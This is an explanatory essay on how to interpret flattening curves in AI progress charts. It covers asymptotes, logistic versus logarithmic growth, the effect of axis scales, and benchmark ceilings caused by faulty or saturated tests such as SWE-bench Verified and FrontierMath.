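# How to read a curve that appears to flatten: ceilings, slowdowns and stalls in AI forecasting

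## What an asymptote is, and three ways a curve can flatten

An asymptote is a line that a curve gets arbitrarily close to as the curve extends to infinity. In calculus, asymptotes help describe how a function behaves far beyond the part shown on a graph. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term more loosely. When the points on a chart of AI progress rise more and more slowly, they say that progress is "approaching an asymptote", usually meaning that it is nearing a level it will never pass.

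Saying that a curve has an asymptote is a much stronger claim than saying that it has become flatter. Some curves flatten because they are approaching a level they will never pass. Others keep flattening forever but still eventually pass every level, and some flatten because somebody stopped paying for growth.

A typical chart in this debate has a benchmark score or a time horizon on its vertical axis, and the date or training compute on its horizontal axis. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers sometimes fit a scaling law to the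 points on such a chart, which is a formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, data or size. They use it to predict how well a larger model will perform.

### Limits and asymptotes

Take the function f(x) = 2 + 1/x. At x = 10 its value is 2.1, at x = 100 it is 2.01 and at x = 1,000 it is 2.001. The value never equals 2, but it comes as close to 2 as anyone could ask, and mathematicians say that the function has the limit 2 as x goes to infinity. OpenStax's *Limits at Infinity and Asymptotes*, a chapter of a free calculus textbook, makes this exact. A function f has the limit L at infinity if for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a number N such that

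|f(x) − L| < ε for all x > N.

For 2 + 1/x and a tolerance of one thousandth, N = 1,000 is large enough. When such an L exists, the line y = L is a horizontal asymptote of the function. This curve approaches its asymptote from above, as the prediction error of an AI model does during training. The limit is a floor instead of a ceiling, and the same reasoning applies with the directions reversed.

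An asymptote can be horizontal, vertical or slanted. UT Austin's *Infinite Limits* defines a line x = a as a vertical asymptote if f(x) → ∞ or f(x) → −∞ as x approaches a from at least one side. The function 3/(x − 4), for example, has one at x = 4. If x is time, a curve that rises along a vertical asymptote reaches infinity on a finite date, which is what "finite-time singularity" means in arguments about AI. A slanted line y = mx + b, with m not zero, is an asymptote if f(x) − (mx + b) → 0 as x → ∞. OpenStax gives the example (3x² + 4x)/(x + 2), which long division turns into 3x − 2 + 4/(x + 2). The last term approaches zero as x grows, so the curve approaches the line y = 3x − 2 while still growing without limit. When people speak of an asymptote in AI progress, they mean a horizontal one.

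A curve can touch or cross its horizontal asymptote, though many people believe it can't. James Madison University's *Limits Involving Infinity* lists this belief as a common misconception and suggests that students carry it over from something they heard about vertical asymptotes. The function (cos x)/x + 1 has the asymptote y = 1 and crosses it infinitely often, in ever smaller swings. So an asymptote isn't always a ceiling, but it is one for a curve that only rises, because such a curve could never come back down to its limit after passing it.

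A curve's limit also depends on which variable is growing. The amount an animal eats levels off as the available food increases, which is a limit with respect to food supply rather than time. For AI, the variable could be time, compute or data, and a limit in one need not be a limit in another. Suppose a test score follows 100 − 100/C, where C is training compute in some unit. As compute grows, the score approaches 100. If the developer's budget holds C at 20 from next year on, the score over time settles at 95. Both limits are correct, so "progress has an asymptote" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the variable.

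### Flattening for ever without a ceiling

A curve can rise without limit even as its slope falls towards zero. The most common mistake about flattening curves is to assume that gains shrinking towards zero mean the total is approaching a final value. The natural logarithm, ln x, is the standard counterexample. Its slope is 1/x, so one more unit of x adds about a thousandth at x = 1,000 and about a millionth at x = 1,000,000. Yet ln x exceeds 10 once x is above e^10, roughly 22,000, and it exceeds any number M once x is above e^M. The square root of x also has a slope that falls towards zero, 1/(2√x), and it exceeds any positive number M once x is above M². Neither curve has a horizontal asymptote, because both grow without limit. Neither has a slanted asymptote, because any straight line they approached would need a slope of zero.

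A curve that never falls has a finite limit exactly when it is bounded above, meaning that there is some number it never exceeds. Suppose the curve is bounded above, and let L be the smallest number it never exceeds. The curve must at some point exceed any given level below L, or that level would be a smaller bound. Because the curve never falls, it then stays between that level and L. This holds for every level below L, so L is the limit. Conversely, a curve that never falls cannot exceed its own limit, so a finite limit is a bound. A bounded curve that sometimes falls may have no limit, as with sin x, which swings between −1 and 1 forever.

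This result applies to a common kind of AI chart, the plot of the best score to date on a benchmark. That score can never fall, and on a test with a top mark of 100% it can never exceed 100%. If the record continued forever, it would therefore have a limit. The theorem does not determine whether that limit is 100% or a lower number such as 93%, or when the record will come near it.

### Two curves that look alike

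The function 10 ln x has no ceiling, but 1000(1 − x^−0.01) does. As x grows, x^−0.01 shrinks towards zero, so the second function approaches 1000 without ever reaching it.

| x | 10 ln x (no ceiling) | 1000(1 − x^−0.01) (ceiling at 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| one million | 138 | 129 |
| one billion | 207 | 187 |
| 10^30 | 691 | 499 |
| 10^100 | 2303 | 900 |

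Each time x grows tenfold, the logarithm gains the same amount, about 23 points, so it grows without limit. The capped curve gains 22.8 points from x = 1 to x = 10, but each later tenfold increase adds 2.3% less than the one before. Over infinitely many steps, these gains total exactly 1000.

Measurements with any noise may well not distinguish the two. Telling them apart is even harder if the analyst can also adjust the coefficient of the logarithm, as people fitting curves normally do, because 9.7 ln x stays within half a point of the capped curve from x = 1 to x = 1,000. Benchmark scores that vary by a point or two could fit either formula.

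The example also shows that people can be right that a ceiling exists and still learn almost nothing from it about the next ten years. The ceiling at 1000 is real, but it is irrelevant for most purposes, because x must reach about 10^30 for the curve to get halfway there and 10^100 for it to get nine tenths of the way. A forecaster who cares about values of x up to a billion loses little by ignoring the ceiling.

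### Exponential growth, logistic growth and the inflection point

Most talk of ceilings in forecasting has one pair of formulas behind it. Exponential growth from a starting value P₀ follows

P(t) = P₀e^(rt),

which is the solution of dP/dt = rP. The amount added per unit of time is proportional to the amount already there. Two quantities need separate names here. The increment is the amount added per step, and the growth rate is that amount divided by the current level. In exponential growth the increment keeps rising while the growth rate stays at r.

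Logistic growth adds a ceiling K, which biologists call the carrying capacity:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K), with the solution P(t) = P₀Ke^(rt) / ((K − P₀) + P₀e^(rt)).

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised this equation in the 1830s and 1840s to describe populations that run short of resources. While P is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As P nears K, the bracket approaches zero and so does growth. The result is an S-curve, or sigmoid, with a horizontal asymptote at K.

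In *The Logistic Equation*, Strang and Herman apply the exponential and logistic formulas to the white-tailed deer of Kentucky. The state wildlife department estimated the herd at 900,000 before the 2004 hunting season, and a herd with plenty of food and no predators doubles every three years, which makes r about 0.231. With a carrying capacity, K, of 1,072,764, the logistic formula predicts about 979,000 deer after three years, while the exponential formula predicts 1.8 million. The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly two only because the logistic formula includes K.

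The point at which an S-curve stops accelerating is easy to confuse with its ceiling. OpenStax's *Derivatives and the Shape of a Graph* calls a curve concave up where its slope is rising and concave down where its slope is falling, and an inflection point is a place where a continuous curve changes from one to the other. Differentiating the logistic equation once more gives

d²P/dt² = r(1 − 2P/K) · dP/dt,

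which is zero when P = K/2. On a logistic curve, then, the increment is largest at half the ceiling, a result that OpenStax leaves to its readers as an exercise. At that moment the curve has begun to slow, and half of the eventual total is still to come.

Unlike the increment, the growth rate on a logistic curve declines from the start, long before the inflection point, because it equals r(1 − P/K). It also declines on a straight line. A quantity that goes from 10 to 20 to 30 grows by 100% and then by 50%, though it gains 10 each time. A falling growth rate is therefore weak evidence of an inflection point and weaker evidence of a ceiling.

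Even with a genuine inflection point, you can work out the ceiling only if you already know which type of curve you have. If growth is fastest at a level of 100, a logistic curve has its ceiling at 200. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve, which cancer researchers use to model tumour growth, has its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling, so its ceiling would be about 272. The function ln(1 + x²) accelerates until x = 1 and slows after that, but it has no ceiling.

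### Levelling off, slowing without a ceiling, and stalling

A plateau is a stretch of data with little or no change, whatever the cause. Any of three processes may produce a plateau, or a curve approaching one, and they lead to very different forecasts.

A curve levels off when it approaches a finite ceiling by smaller and smaller gains while the conditions stay the same. The size of the Kentucky herd does this in the logistic model. More time, or more of whatever is on the horizontal axis, can add at most the remaining distance to the ceiling.

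When a curve slows without a ceiling, its gains also keep shrinking, but the total still grows past every bound, as with the logarithm and the square root. Every target can be reached with enough x. For 10 ln x, each further 23 points takes about ten times as much x, which may be more than anyone is willing to pay for. The obstacle is then the cost of x, which can fall.

A stall is a slowdown or halt caused by a change in an input, a method or a decision. Suppose x in 10 ln x is a company's research budget, and the company freezes it at 100. Plotted against time, the curve goes flat at 46.1, as flat as a curve at its ceiling, although the formula has no ceiling. Growth resumes when the company raises the budget again.

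Levelling off and stalling can look identical on a chart. Part of the difference is what the speaker holds fixed, because a ceiling applies only under particular conditions. For example, a pasture's carrying capacity limits the size of the herd, but a farmer can raise that limit by adding a second pasture. Similarly, someone who says a training method has levelled off may agree on every fact with someone who says AI progress has stalled until a better method arrives. They really disagree only if one of them thinks no available change of method would raise the ceiling.

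### Why an asymptote belongs to a model

The definition of a limit concerns all x beyond some N, but a data set has finitely many points and ends at some finite x. A smooth rising curve through any finite set of rising points can level off just above the last point, level off at ten times that height, or never level off. A finite set of points cannot itself have an asymptote, so "the data have an asymptote" is shorthand for the claim that a certain function describes the process and that this function has an asymptote.

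The support for such a claim has to come partly from outside the curve. Sometimes that support is very good, as when a test has a top mark or a dish of bacteria holds only so much food. In other cases the ceiling is an assumption that isn't visible in the finished graph. For the Kentucky deer, Strang and Herman calculated the ceiling, K, from land area rather than from the herd's past growth. They took the average density in the 32 counties with reported figures, about 27 deer per square mile, assumed that it held for the whole state, and multiplied it by the state's 39,732 square miles. Their graph shows the herd bending smoothly towards a dashed line at 1,072,764 because they had already set the ceiling at that number.

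When an analyst estimates a ceiling by fitting a curve to data, the estimate depends on the chosen family of curves, and early data often constrain it poorly. A claim that progress is approaching an asymptote can be tested only if it includes a level, a variable and the conditions under which the level should hold. For example, a measurement of 51 would disprove the claim that a rising quantity will never exceed 50 under the same conditions. No finite measurement can disprove the claim that a ceiling exists somewhere, since the ceiling could always be higher, and no plateau can disprove the claim that there is no ceiling, since growth could always resume.

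## How the axes of a plot make a curve bend or straighten

Whether a curve bends depends on its axes as well as the data. The same measurements can curve upwards on one chart and downwards on another, even when both charts are correct.

A quantity measured once a year might be 100, 200, 350, 550 and then 800. It grows by 100, 150, 200 and then 250, so its line on an ordinary chart gets steeper every year. But the ratio of each number to the one before falls from 2 to 1.75, 1.57 and then 1.45. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 100 to 200 is the same as from 400 to 800. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the line therefore climbs less each year and bends downwards.

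The first chart shows growth accelerating because the increment is rising, and the second shows it slowing because the growth rate is falling. Both readings are correct, and neither reveals a ceiling. The numbers follow the formula 25n² + 25n + 50, where n is the year, and this has no ceiling. On the logarithmic chart the curve would bend downwards forever, yet in year 100 the value would be 252,550 and still growing by 2% a year.

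The choice of chart affects the forecast. Extending the last segment in a straight line gives 1,050 for the sixth year on a linear axis, which repeats the last increment, and 1,164 on a logarithmic axis, which repeats the last ratio. The formula gives 1,100. Analysts of METR's time horizons make the same choice when they decide whether to fit the raw values or their logarithms.

### Which function each axis straightens

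Log-vertical and log-horizontal charts each have one logarithmic axis, and log-log charts have two. A logit axis is a vertical axis that stretches the space near an assumed ceiling K. The table shows which way each function's curve bends as x grows, over the range where x and the function are both positive.

| Function | Linear | Log-vertical | Log-horizontal | Log-log | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
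| Exponential, e^(rx) | up | straight | up | up | up |
| Power law, x^a | up if a > 1, down if a < 1 | down | up | straight | down, then up |
| Logarithm, ln x | down | down | straight | down | down, then up |
| Logistic with ceiling K | up, then down | down | up, then down | up, then down | straight |
| Power law plus a constant, K − x^(−a) | down | down | down | down | down |

The first three functions eventually exceed any K, and their logit curves rise to infinity as the functions approach K. No axis in the table straightens the last function.

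A downward bend means the gain per unit of time is shrinking on a linear chart, or the percentage growth rate is falling on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Exponential growth, P₀e^(rt), is a straight line with slope r on the logarithmic chart because its logarithm is ln P₀ + rt. Growth slower than exponential bends below a straight line there, even if the quantity rises by the same amount every year.

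A log-log chart straightens power laws, because the logarithm of cx^a is ln c + a ln x. If a rising curve bends downwards on such a chart, each tenfold increase in x multiplies the quantity by less than the previous one did. When x is time, the bend also depends on the date from which time is counted. The five-number series bends upwards on a log-log chart if its years are numbered 1 to 5, but downwards if they are numbered 2021 to 2025, because a logarithmic axis is almost linear over such a narrow range of large numbers. A claim that progress follows a power of time is therefore incomplete without a starting date.

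AI researchers often use log-log charts to plot a model's loss, a measure of prediction error, against compute. A reader may learn little from the slope of such a chart, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In a chart he takes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, loss falls in a straight line from one corner to the other. The line looks steep only because each axis covers just the range of the data. Halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took a million times as much compute. Ord also notes that the corresponding curve in DeepMind's later Chinchilla paper is not quite straight on log-log axes, which means that returns were worse than a power law predicts. A falling power law with a constant added to it bends in this way because it flattens towards the constant.

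The logit of a level P with ceiling K is ln(P/(K − P)), the logarithm of the ratio of the distance covered to the distance left. On a logistic curve this ratio grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line with slope r. On a test with a top mark of 100%, equal steps on a logit axis lead from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A linear axis would show these steps as gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, and progress would appear to be ending. The logit chart shows a steady climb because its axis places 100% infinitely far up, but a straight line on it still represents a score that levels off towards 100%.

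If the points bend downwards on a logit axis, the true ceiling may be lower than the assumed one. A score that levels off at 90% goes flat on a chart that assumes 100%. The curve may also be an S-curve that isn't logistic. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which benchmark scores followed an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, and offers an explanation. Suppose a language model produces an answer of T tokens, or word fragments, one at a time and must get every one right. If the chance of success on each token is independent of the others and equals e^(−L), where L is the part of the loss that more training can remove, the accuracy is e^(−LT). When L falls as a power of compute, the accuracy follows a Gompertz curve against log compute. On a logit axis, that curve bends downwards over its lower part and then straightens, although its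 ceiling is 100% throughout.

### Steady progress or diminishing returns

Suppose a model scores 20 points with one unit of compute and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. It then scores 30 at 10 units, 40 at 100 and 50 at 1,000. These points lie on a straight line if the horizontal axis is logarithmic. If the axis is linear and runs from 0 to 1,000, the rise from 20 to 40 takes up the leftmost tenth of the chart, and the rise from 40 to 50 takes up the rest. The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, even though it seems about to level off on the linear axis.

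In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The article's charts plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against compute used in training and compute used in answering, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. According to the caption, performance "smoothly improves" with both. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord describes the same results as a "disappointing logarithmic increase", since each further gain of the same size requires a constant multiple of the compute needed for the last. He says that such charts make progress look better than it is, whereas charts with a logarithmic vertical axis make exponential progress look merely linear.

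In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He describes "continuous and predictable gains" and argues that the economic value of each step in intelligence rises so fast that exponentially growing investment makes sense. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord also calls the gains steady, but says that they come from exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot grow for ever. They agree about the shape of the curve but differ over how long anyone will be able and willing to pay for the next multiple of resources. No chart can support Altman's remark that a developer can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money", because a straight line is evidence only over the range that has been tested.

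Plotting against the date can hide diminishing returns to compute. In Forethought's essay on scaling, Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. At that rate, the model in the example above would gain roughly 11 points every year, so its scores would form a straight line against time even though each extra unit of compute added less.

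How much a logarithmic curve limits further gains depends on the starting cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave AI agents much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and warns that modest further gains on hard tasks need exponentially larger budgets. Yet at the highest limit, 50 million tokens, an average run cost only about $10. Several more doublings are therefore affordable, though an evaluation with many tasks and repeats multiplies the cost.

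A downward bend is more serious on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis than on a linear one, because it means that gains shrink even when the input is multiplied by the same amount each time. The evidence on whether this happens with token budgets is mixed. In a later study of seven models on two simulated network attacks, AISI found no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by contrast, reports that performance stopped improving past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covered. The test set-up may cause such a plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that gains from larger budgets varied sharply between benchmarks, and cautions that different tools or a different use of the tokens might produce larger gains on the benchmarks where it found weak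 ones.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a stronger claim than Ord's. It plots the points gained per tenfold increase in compute on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and finds that this gain is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.554, so each tenfold increase would add only about 28% as much as the one before. Gains that shrink by a fixed factor add up to a finite total, and the fitted curve levels off near 95%. But the scaling law behind the curve already includes a constant limit, and gains on any exam with a maximum score must shrink near that maximum.

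A chart that covers only the middle of an S-curve can also make it look like a logarithm. Ord describes *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran models on the same problems up to thousands of times and kept the best answers. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the results looked straight while the success rate climbed from about 20% to about 80%, but they formed an S over a wider range. This is expected, because a logistic curve stays within 1.7 percentage points of a straight line between those two levels.

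### Growth rate against level

An analyst who suspects a ceiling can plot the growth rate against the level instead of plotting the level against time. Using evenly spaced measurements, the analyst divides the change in level between each neighbouring pair by the later level, then plots the result against the earlier level. Dividing by the earlier level works nearly as well when the steps are small. When they are large, the points of a logistic curve fall on an exactly straight line only if the change is divided by the later level.

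On a plot of growth rate against level, an exponential forms a horizontal line because its growth rate is the same at every level. A logistic curve forms a falling straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling, so the ceiling can be read off the horizontal axis. A power of time, t^a, has a growth rate of roughly a/t. Its points also fall, but more and more gently, and never reach zero.

For the five-number series, this method gives growth rates of 0.50, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.31 at levels 100, 200, 350 and 550. A line through the first two points reaches zero at 800, so after three measurements an analyst could have fitted a logistic curve exactly to the data, with a ceiling of 800. That curve predicts 516 for the fourth year, but the actual value is 550. A line through the second and third points puts the ceiling at 1,190, and one through the third and fourth puts it at 1,772. If the series were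 truly logistic, each pair of points would give the same ceiling. Instead, the estimated ceiling rises as the series grows, as it does for any power of time.

Noise distorts this plot badly because each growth rate depends on the difference between two measurements. If the levels are 500 and 550 and each has a typical error of 2%, the difference of 50 has a typical error of about 15, or 30%. Measuring more often makes the problem worse, since the differences shrink while the errors don't.

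Noise can also create a downward slope where none exists. If one measurement of an exponential is too high, its point moves right, because the level looks higher, and down, because the next increment looks smaller. If the measurement is too low, the point moves left and up. Both errors tilt the cloud of points downwards, especially when the levels are close together, and a steady exponential can then look like a logistic curve approaching a ceiling.

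### Distance to an assumed ceiling

The other diagnostic plot shows the logarithm of the remaining distance between each measurement and a guessed ceiling K, against time. If the quantity closes a fixed share of the remaining distance at every step, the points fall in a straight line. A logistic curve nearly does this once it is close to its ceiling. For a power law plus a constant, the distance shrinks as a power of x, so the horizontal axis must also be logarithmic for the points to fall in a straight line.

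The series 36, 68, 84, 92, 96 halves its distance to 100 at every step. The table shows the effect of guessing its ceiling too low or too high.

| Assumed ceiling | Remaining distances | Each distance divided by the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 61, 29, 13, 5, 1 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.38, 0.20 |
| 100 | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 104 | 68, 36, 20, 12, 8 | 0.53, 0.56, 0.60, 0.67 |

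If the distance between the scores and their ceiling shrinks by a constant ratio, it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. With the ceiling set at 97, the line bends steeply downwards, and the next measurement, 98, can't be plotted because its distance is negative and has no logarithm. With the ceiling set at 104, the line flattens out, because the scores never exceed 100 and the distance therefore never falls below 4. An analyst can try several ceilings and keep the one that gives the straightest line.

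When a test's top mark is known to be attainable, the distance left to the ceiling is the error rate. In the model that Fogelson and colleagues describe, the error rate near the top is about LT, so it falls in a straight line when both error rate and compute are plotted on logarithmic scales. With the exponents from the Chinchilla paper, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. On an ordinary chart, the same improvement looks like a flat line just under 100%.

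Searching for the ceiling that gives the straightest line can succeed even when there is no ceiling. For any three evenly spaced measurements with shrinking gains, some ceiling K puts all three on a perfectly straight line. The function 10 ln x, which grows without limit, takes the values 0, 6.9 and 11.0 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and a ceiling of 16.7 puts them on a straight line. That line predicts 13.4 at x = 4, and the true value is 13.9. A benchmark error of half a point would hide the difference, but the function passes 16.7 soon after x = 5.

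Noise distorts this plot most at the right-hand end, where the evidence about the ceiling is strongest. An error of two points barely changes a distance of 64, but it can turn a distance of 4 into 2 or 6, a threefold range. If an error carries a measurement past the assumed ceiling, the point cannot be plotted, and an analyst who ignores it loses the best evidence that the ceiling is too low.

### Judging a fit from few points

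Fitting a curve and checking where the points fall around it is often more reliable than judging a bend by eye. If the curve is right and the errors are random, the points should scatter on both sides. A March 2026 Substack essay, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, applies this test to exponentials that Ethan Mollick, a management professor, fitted to benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the eight latest models all fall below the fitted curve. If each point were equally likely to land on either side, independently of the others, all eight would land on the same side about once in 128 tries.

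The test has little power when a chart has few points. On GDPval, which compares AI output with the work of human professionals, the exponential fits very closely, but the chart has only five points, and the essay notes that a piece of a parabola would probably fit them too. The nine points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, are somewhat more informative. The exponential runs above the scores at both ends and below them in the middle, which suggests that it curves upward too much. According to the essay, a straight line, which also has no ceiling, would probably fit those nine points about as well.

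## Flattening caused by the measure: tests with a top score

A score out of 100 can't rise for ever, so a chart of such scores must flatten at some point, even if the systems taking the test keep improving at the same pace. Suppose a model's ability, a, rises by one unit a year, and the test converts ability into a score by the formula

score = 100/(1 + e^(−a)).

| Ability a | Score (%) | Gain in a year (points) | Error rate (%) |
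|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | | 50.0 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 26.9 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

These scores form a straight line on a logit axis. The yearly gains in points shrink, but the error rate falls by 46% in the first year and by more than half in each later year.

The last few points can matter more than the first few. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and each step succeeds independently at the rate in the table. A model that scores 88% then finishes the job 8% of the time, compared with 38% of the time for a model that scores 95% and 70% for one that scores 98%.

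The formula treats all questions as equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and the mix affects where and how sharply the curve bends. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year, and the designers spread 100 questions so evenly that each unit lets a model answer ten more. The score then rises by ten points a year until it reaches 100, where it abruptly goes flat. If the designers add a few very hard questions, the score rises more slowly near the top.

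### Faulty questions and the practical ceiling

A model can reach the top score only if every question is answerable and marked correctly. If correct answers are marked wrong on 15% of the questions, a model that always answers correctly scores 85%.

A flattening score is hard to interpret when some of the test's questions are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project, and a model solves it if its change to the code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks,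 and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, so a model working only from the descriptions could reach roughly 84%. If no model had passed a faulty task, the failure rate on the sound tasks would have fallen from 10.4% to 3.2% over the same six months. Progress would then have appeared to slow because models were rapidly approaching a ceiling created by the faulty tasks.

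But some models did pass faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain. In one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes for the software it was fixing. All the models the company checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks, so they had seen some of the material in training. Readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the six-month gain came from better programming and how much from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

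OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. Some of the broken tasks can evidently still be passed, because the best score is about ten points above the 70% that would be possible if none could.

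Faults can also raise scores. Some of the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may also guess or remember an unstated requirement. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which would mean a ceiling of 76–85%. An estimate of the share of faulty questions therefore gives only a rough ceiling, which memorisation and lenient marking can raise. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

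Epoch AI underestimated the errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. It originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338.

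The correction changes how an earlier plateau looks. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. The share solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Including other runs from several models raised the share to 57%, and Epoch estimated that it would stay below 70% however many times the models were run. After allowing for 10% of the problems being faulty, Epoch concluded that about 20% of the set was probably beyond the models of the time.

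The 10% allowance now looks far too small. If a third of the problems had errors that made correct answers fail, even a perfect solver would have stopped at about 67%, close to the limit Epoch estimated for the models. The totals don't show how many of the unsolved problems were faulty, so they can't establish that the errors caused the plateau, but they do undermine the conclusion that a fifth of the set was too hard.

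### When a test no longer separates the best systems

Even a test without faults stops being useful for ranking the best models once they all score about the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, they call it stagnated, because better models may still spread the scores out again.

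The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from major developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one, the researchers took the five best scores and computed an index,

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise expected from a limited number of questions. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the study counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

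These counts depend heavily on how the study measures noise. On a test of 400 questions, for example, the best model might score 92% and the fifth best 90%. The study replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. This gives a standard error of 9 points and an index of 0.95. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 2 points and the index is 0.38. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their own data. Using the full number of questions barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of the study's five. So the ranking is more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

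The index also can't test the second half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. On the same 400-question test, scores of 32% and 30% would give an index of 0.98, higher than the index for 92% and 90%, even though the best model gets 68% of the questions wrong. The researchers acknowledge that tight clustering at a low level doesn't mean that models have mastered the task. It also doesn't show that models have reached a limit, because several companies may be at the same stage.

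Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as one would expect if noise hides real differences. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

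### The same model on an easier and a harder test

Researchers often respond to a saturated test by building a harder one. In July 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30% on ARC-AGI-3. The newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the rules. A better model could gain at most 2.5 points over Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-1, but up to 70 points on ARC-AGI-3.

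Scores soon rose on the harder test too. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The results differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The test looks saturated on a chart that uses the 99.9% result, but not on one that uses 62.7%.

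The top score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, came close to the maximum in the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98%, which would match 40 correct answers out of the 41 unpublished problems. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, so part of the rise may come from repairs to the test.

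*FrontierMath Erdős*, a harder successor by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. Epoch AI has since counted 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. Nobody knows whether the rest can be solved within the budget, so the test's practical ceiling is unknown.

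### A measure without a top score can also run out

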